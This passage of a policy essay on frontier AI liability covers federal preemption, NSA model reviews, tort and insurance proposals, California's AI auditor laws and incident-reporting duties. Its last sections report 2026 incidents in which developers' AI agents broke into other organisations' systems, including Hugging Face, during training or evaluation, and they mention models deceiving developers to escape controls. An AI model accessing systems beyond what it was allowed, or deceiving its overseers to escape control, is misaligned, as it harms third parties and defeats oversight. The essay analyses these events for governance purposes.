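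Some supporters of federal regulation have made the same objection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill's narrower preemption won over some critics. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had worried about the June draft, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she still wanted improvements.

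For frontier AI, the case for a floor is stronger than the case for a ceiling, because federal thresholds are likely to be wrong somewhere and a state can correct an omission before Congress does. The main drawback of a floor is the risk of conflicting duties, which Congress can reduce by requiring common forms and definitions. A ceiling would be easier to defend if it applied only to developers and incidents that the federal duties also covered. The July bill's ceiling also applies to smaller developers and to accidents like the insulin error, which its federal duties don't cover.

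### Duties of care and reviews before release

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with two broader proposals that would do more to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. The bill would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, says that the draft would override state AI laws and that no text was public.

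A duty of care requires more than disclosure because a company that honestly disclosed poor safeguards could still break the law. But how strict the duty is depends on how a court or agency interprets it. The Senate proposal also keeps the narrow focus on catastrophic risk while overriding state laws, so its effect on smaller accidents would depend on how much state law it overrode. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

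The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would put those experts in the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying it after a substantial change. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with a possible extension of 30 more.

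A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. According to MeriTalk, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. That rule would keep an understaffed agency from delaying a product indefinitely, but a model could also reach the public because the reviewers ran out of time. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

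The bill is stricter than the FRONTIER Act at release but covers a narrower range of dangers. An NSA reviewer checking whether a model helps with weapons would have little reason to test whether it recommends too much insulin. Even with mandatory reviews, someone else would have to find that fault, and someone would have to pay if it killed people.

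## Who would hold the remaining AI risk

Frontier AI laws leave part of the risk to courts, insurers, auditors and the businesses that use AI models. Today, none of them has all four things it needs to control its share: a duty to act, the power to influence developers, information about the danger, and enough money.

| | Duty | Power | Information | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Decide the cases that victims bring | Award damages, normally after harm | Can order developers to hand over records | No more than the developer and its insurers can pay |
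| Insurers | Pay the claims a policy covers | Refuse cover or charge more, if the developer wants cover | What the client lets them see | Up to the limit of the policy |
| Auditors | Mostly what their contract requires | Report problems | Depends on the developer, unless a law grants access | Usually from the developer |
| Businesses that use models | Take reasonable care towards customers and others | Limit or stop their own use | How the model performs for them | Varies widely |

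### Can lawsuits do most of the work?

Tort law, which decides when people must pay for harm they cause, already applies to AI developers. If a developer's carelessness injures someone or damages property, the victim can sue without waiting for a new statute. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that lawsuits should supplement regulation and cannot replace it.

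They see advantages in lawsuits. A court can judge each case on its facts, while an agency's rules may lag behind the technology. Courts spread over fifty states are also harder for an industry to capture than one agency. But victims may struggle to connect their loss with a model. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The threat of damages is also a poor deterrent for an overconfident developer. If five companies assess the same danger and one wrongly dismisses it, that company is the most likely to go ahead. And after the worst accidents, a developer would be unable to pay the damages it owed.

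Three months later, Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should come first and other policies should fill its gaps. He argues that developers understand their models better than an agency does, so if they have to pay for the risks they create, they will look for the cheapest ways to reduce them. Weil accepts that no court could collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so he would charge developers for that risk when their models cause smaller harms.

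In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 in harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer would pay that $2 billion as punitive damages even though the catastrophe did not happen, and each victim would receive $20 million of it on top of the $100,000.

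Under this simplified calculation, the developer pays for the full risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If systems like this one cause a smaller accident just one time in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct this, the court would have to award $20 billion after an accident, and an award that large might bankrupt the developer too. Weil concedes that his approach works poorly if such warning accidents are unlikely.

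American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the damages are 200 times the loss. Weil wants legislatures to settle the rules in advance. They could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they would have more trouble with a constitutional limit.

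A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate with less evidence, because a jury knows how the system failed. This is a fair objection to a regulator that tries to calculate exactly how much safety is worthwhile, but simpler rules depend less on the estimate. A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities makes sense whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 or 0.02 per cent, while the award under Weil's proposal would fall from $2 billion at the higher figure to $200 million at the lower.

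### Strict liability or negligence

Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. He argues that a negligence rule encourages developers only to adopt established precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for inventing better ones. That is a considerable advantage for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, partly because of what happens when a developer cannot pay. He imagines a developer choosing among three safety programmes to prevent a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A $10 million programme cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent, a $50 million programme to 0.5 per cent, and a $200 million programme to 0.1 per cent. The $200 million programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more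 than the $50 million one but prevents a further $800 million of expected damage.

Suppose the developer has $35 billion to lose. Under strict liability, the middle programme costs it $50 million plus $175 million in expected damages, or $225 million. The most expensive programme costs $200 million plus $35 million, or $235 million, so the developer chooses the middle one. Under negligence, the most expensive programme would free the developer from liability, so it would cost only $200 million and the developer would choose it.

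| What the developer could lose | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million programme | $50 million programme |
| $35 billion | $50 million programme | $200 million programme |
| $100 billion | $200 million programme | $200 million programme |

On these figures, negligence does better only for developers with between $30 billion and $37.5 billion to lose. Richer developers would choose the best programme under either rule, and poorer ones would still not choose it under negligence. The calculation also assumes that courts would demand the best programme and never make a mistake. Negligence can therefore reduce the problem of limited assets, but most of the problem would remain.

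Ramakrishnan worries more that liability gives developers a reason not to study their models' dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use the resulting records against them. Society needs developers to do this research, because much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies that build it. A developer that already faces a ruinous claim may also take bigger risks, since it has little left to lose and a new product might earn enough to save it.

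He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate a harm or to hire independent evaluators, and could make directors personally liable after some catastrophes. When a model behaves outrageously, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, courts could let the victim's family take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help victims because many of the experts who could testify have friends or former colleagues at the AI companies, or own shares in them.

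Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that liability is not enough without regulation in advance. Weil's plan also includes something close to advance regulation. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which he was due to defend liability as the central pillar of AI governance, along with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities. Under his plan, a developer could not release its model if it could neither buy insurance nor raise enough capital to cover its own losses. The insurer would then decide which models reach the public. Weil calls the plan a hybrid of liability and regulation.

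### Europe's new product rules

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Victims will instead depend on national law and on a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect once the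 victim has shown that one is likely.

This would help the families in a case like the insulin error, because they could sue the model's maker without proving who made a mistake in training. In the United States, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer was that it counts only when it is part of a physical device.

The directive covers less of the risk from frontier AI than from everyday AI products. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, so a company cannot use it to recover the cost of dealing with a cyberattack. It also doesn't cover an accident during a developer's internal tests if the model has never been on the market. The directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so victims of a very large accident could win a judgment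 that nobody can pay.

### Insurers that may not want the business

An insurer can influence a developer only by offering it a policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude claims arising from generative AI. But some insurers at Lloyd's of London sell policies through the start-up Armilla, and these policies pay out when an AI tool performs badly.

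This kind of cover suits a business whose chatbot may give customers wrong answers. Such mistakes are frequent and fairly small, so an insurer can use its past claims to adjust its prices. It cannot price catastrophic AI risks this way, and Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers might find them prohibitively difficult, or even impossible, to insure.

Trout agrees that the market is unlikely to solve this alone, but thinks a well-designed law could. He gives several reasons why developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, and some of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its competitors. Startup founders tend to be overconfident. A serious accident would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, and the developer that caused it would bear only part of that loss.

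Trout's preferred law would require the few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. It would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer that insures itself brings in no outsider to check its work. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse, because many insurers would compete to sell the policies and none would have enough at stake to hire people who understand frontier AI.

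A mutual for AI developers would have far fewer members than the American nuclear pool. The owners of 95 reactors can raise about $15 billion by contributing $158 million per reactor. Five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise the same amount, or $40 billion each to pay for the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. Developers also use similar methods, so the same flaw could lead to claims against several of them at once. The mutual could still inspect its members and press them to be careful, but victims of the worst accidents would need another source of compensation.

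Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025 that frontier developers share liability for losses that the responsible company cannot pay. Suppose one of five developers has $50 billion in assets and does $250 billion of damage. The other four would owe the remaining $200 billion, or $50 billion each if they split it equally. Each developer would therefore have a strong reason to worry about a careless competitor.

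Sharing the loss doesn't give the careless developer any more to lose, because it was already going to lose everything. The rule would have to work through pressure from other developers, as the shared nuclear charge does through INPO. But AI developers compete directly and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets, while utilities rarely compete for the same customers and have few secrets from one another. AI developers would need an inspection body they all trusted, and perhaps an exemption from competition law, before any of them could fairly be held responsible for the others.

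### Auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills meant to establish a new kind of private AI auditor. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

The first AI version of SB 813 would have required the attorney general to license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. The final law includes neither the defence nor the presumption. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

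Those early drafts reflected a broader idea of private governance, in which developers volunteer to follow a private regulator's rules in return for some legal protection. Because joining is optional, the private system has to compete with ordinary law. If there are several private regulators, they may also compete for developers by being lenient, so the government needs some way to keep standards from falling.

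Legal protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also weakens the lawsuits that are supposed to push them above the minimum. The first draft would have weakened those lawsuits most, because a certificate could have defeated the claim of someone injured by a careless developer. The later draft's presumption mattered less, because the victim in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It would have mattered more if courts had adopted Ramakrishnan's proposal to let victims of outrageous behaviour by a model reach a jury without that proof.

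The final law preserves liability but gives developers less reason to take part. It does not require developers to hire a verifier, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an assessment to reassure customers or to show a jury. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects more audits to become required or customary, and that she sees the laws as a first step.

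Neither law will have much effect soon. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, but the state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. The state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of how a company complies with state law. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an early version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

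### Who pays, who gets access and who is qualified

SB 813 lets a verifier take money from the company it assesses, as long as the fee is at the market rate and does not depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying only for a good report, but the verifier may still worry that a bad report will lose it the next contract, the same pressure that rating agencies faced.

AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for twelve months after the audit. Without that waiting period, an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to displease it. However, the law also forbids relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

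The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes another way to pay evaluators, proposed by the developer Anthropic. Funding would come from the government or a common fund, so that evaluators could stay financially independent of any one developer. The plan would also require developers of advanced AI to undergo independent evaluation, and would give evaluators access to the companies' most capable models and unredacted risk reports.

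Independent testers need access as much as they need money. Ramakrishnan points out that they currently depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, which gives them a reason to avoid offending developers. Illinois's SB 315, as its legislature passed it, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe, but the developer cannot avoid the audit by refusing access.

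There are also few people who can do the work. Technology trade groups told California legislators that the market for AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and too few resources for complex audits. By then, legislators had removed audit requirements from several AI bills, including SB 53. Legislatures hesitate to require audits while qualified auditors are scarce, but few firms will train auditors until someone requires audits. By setting auditor qualifications first, California may make a later audit requirement easier to pass.

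Investigating even one AI incident can be expensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the non-profit METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news summary on the website of state Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the computing alone cost about $400,000. OpenAI provided that computing free, and METR did its analysis with an OpenAI model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

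OpenAI's help made the inquiry possible, and METR had good practical reasons to accept it. But a less cooperative developer could have withheld its records or computing power. A related model used as an investigator might also miss behaviour that it would itself produce. Public funding and a choice of analytical tools would reduce both problems.

### Businesses that use AI models

A hospital, bank or retailer that uses an AI model has more control over the model's effects than over the model itself. It can choose which tasks to give the model, have an employee check the answers, and stop using it. A hospital could require a pharmacist to approve every dose that a model recommends. The pharmacist would catch some errors, including some whose cause nobody understands.

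However, the hospital usually cannot see the developer's data or methods, and it cannot retrain a model it reaches only through the developer's service. It also sees only its own patients, so it could miss a pattern like the one in the insulin example. The developer could find the pattern only if hospitals report the deaths and someone at the company compares them.

Businesses can pay outsiders to test AI products before using them, and CIO Dive reports that many already do so voluntarily. California's new register should help them find auditors and check their qualifications, and one test could serve many customers if developers agreed to publish the results. But a bank that tests how a model answers its customers learns little about whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. The bank has no reason to pay for a test of that risk, because its own customers are not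 the ones in danger.

Contracts could shift some of the loss back to developers. A large bank may be able to negotiate a promise of compensation, while a small shop will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Without such a promise, the general law may not make the developer pay. Ramakrishnan notes that American developers currently have no duty, in tort or contract, to prevent purely financial losses when a model makes or accepts an offer it shouldn't have.

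Placing more duties on these businesses can also backfire if developers respond by doing less, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. Businesses are best placed to handle risks from how they use an AI model, such as giving it too much authority or failing to check its work. They are poorly placed to handle dangers that come from training, and they have no control over accidents that happen before a developer releases a model.

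### When a developer's own agents break in

Accidents of this last kind happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, reached other organisations' computer systems. The developers were still training or evaluating the agents, so no business that used the models could have prevented the harm.

Whether the law required a developer to report such an incident depended on details that have little to do with how alarming it was.

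| Law | Must the developer report a break-in if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it causes a catastrophe costing over $1 billion, or if the model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in 2026, because the law takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, for example if it seriously damages property or disrupts critical infrastructure |
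| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Probably, as a loss of control, but Congress has not passed it |

SB 53 covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's systems without causing physical harm. It is less certain whether European rules would require a report. A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act also treats some serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but the Act's duties apply most clearly once a model is on the European market.

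OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident in August. California's public records will not show whether it also reported the incident to the state, because SB 53 keeps such reports out of them. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, but it will not name companies. The public may therefore never learn from the state whether a particular developer filed a report or decided that the law did not apply.

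Reporting duties also work poorly when a developer is slow to notice an incident, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would not have helped much, because it starts only once a developer has enough information to believe that an incident has happened, which gives developers that monitor their agents poorly more time to report.

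METR and others provided independent scrutiny afterwards. SB 813 could not have guaranteed that scrutiny even if it had been in force, because it doesn't require developers to admit a verifier. An annual audit like the one in Illinois's bill might have found weak controls before the attack, but it could easily miss a fault in a test that lasts a few days.

The costs fell on more than one party. OpenAI provided METR's computing, while a company in Hugging Face's position has to pay to investigate the break-in, secure its systems and reassure its customers. It may have difficulty recovering those costs from the developer. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging or taking anything. The company may spend a great deal to understand the threat and protect itself, but it cannot sue for those costs alone under American tort law. Federal computer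 crime law might apply if courts treated the model as an agent that could break the law, but they have not settled whether it is one.

A more destructive accident would be easier to fit into existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that asks a model to write a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines, and the owners may be able to sue the company for negligence. The company could have been just as careless in a test where the worm did no damage, but then perhaps no one could sue.

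This is a serious problem for Weil's plan, which relies on lawsuits over small accidents to charge developers for the risk of large ones. A break-in that does little damage can be a valuable warning that a developer has lost control of its agents. But courts can award punitive damages only on top of a successful claim, so a victim with no claim can't get them. Weil's plan would work for such incidents only if legislatures or courts first let victims sue for the cost of responding.
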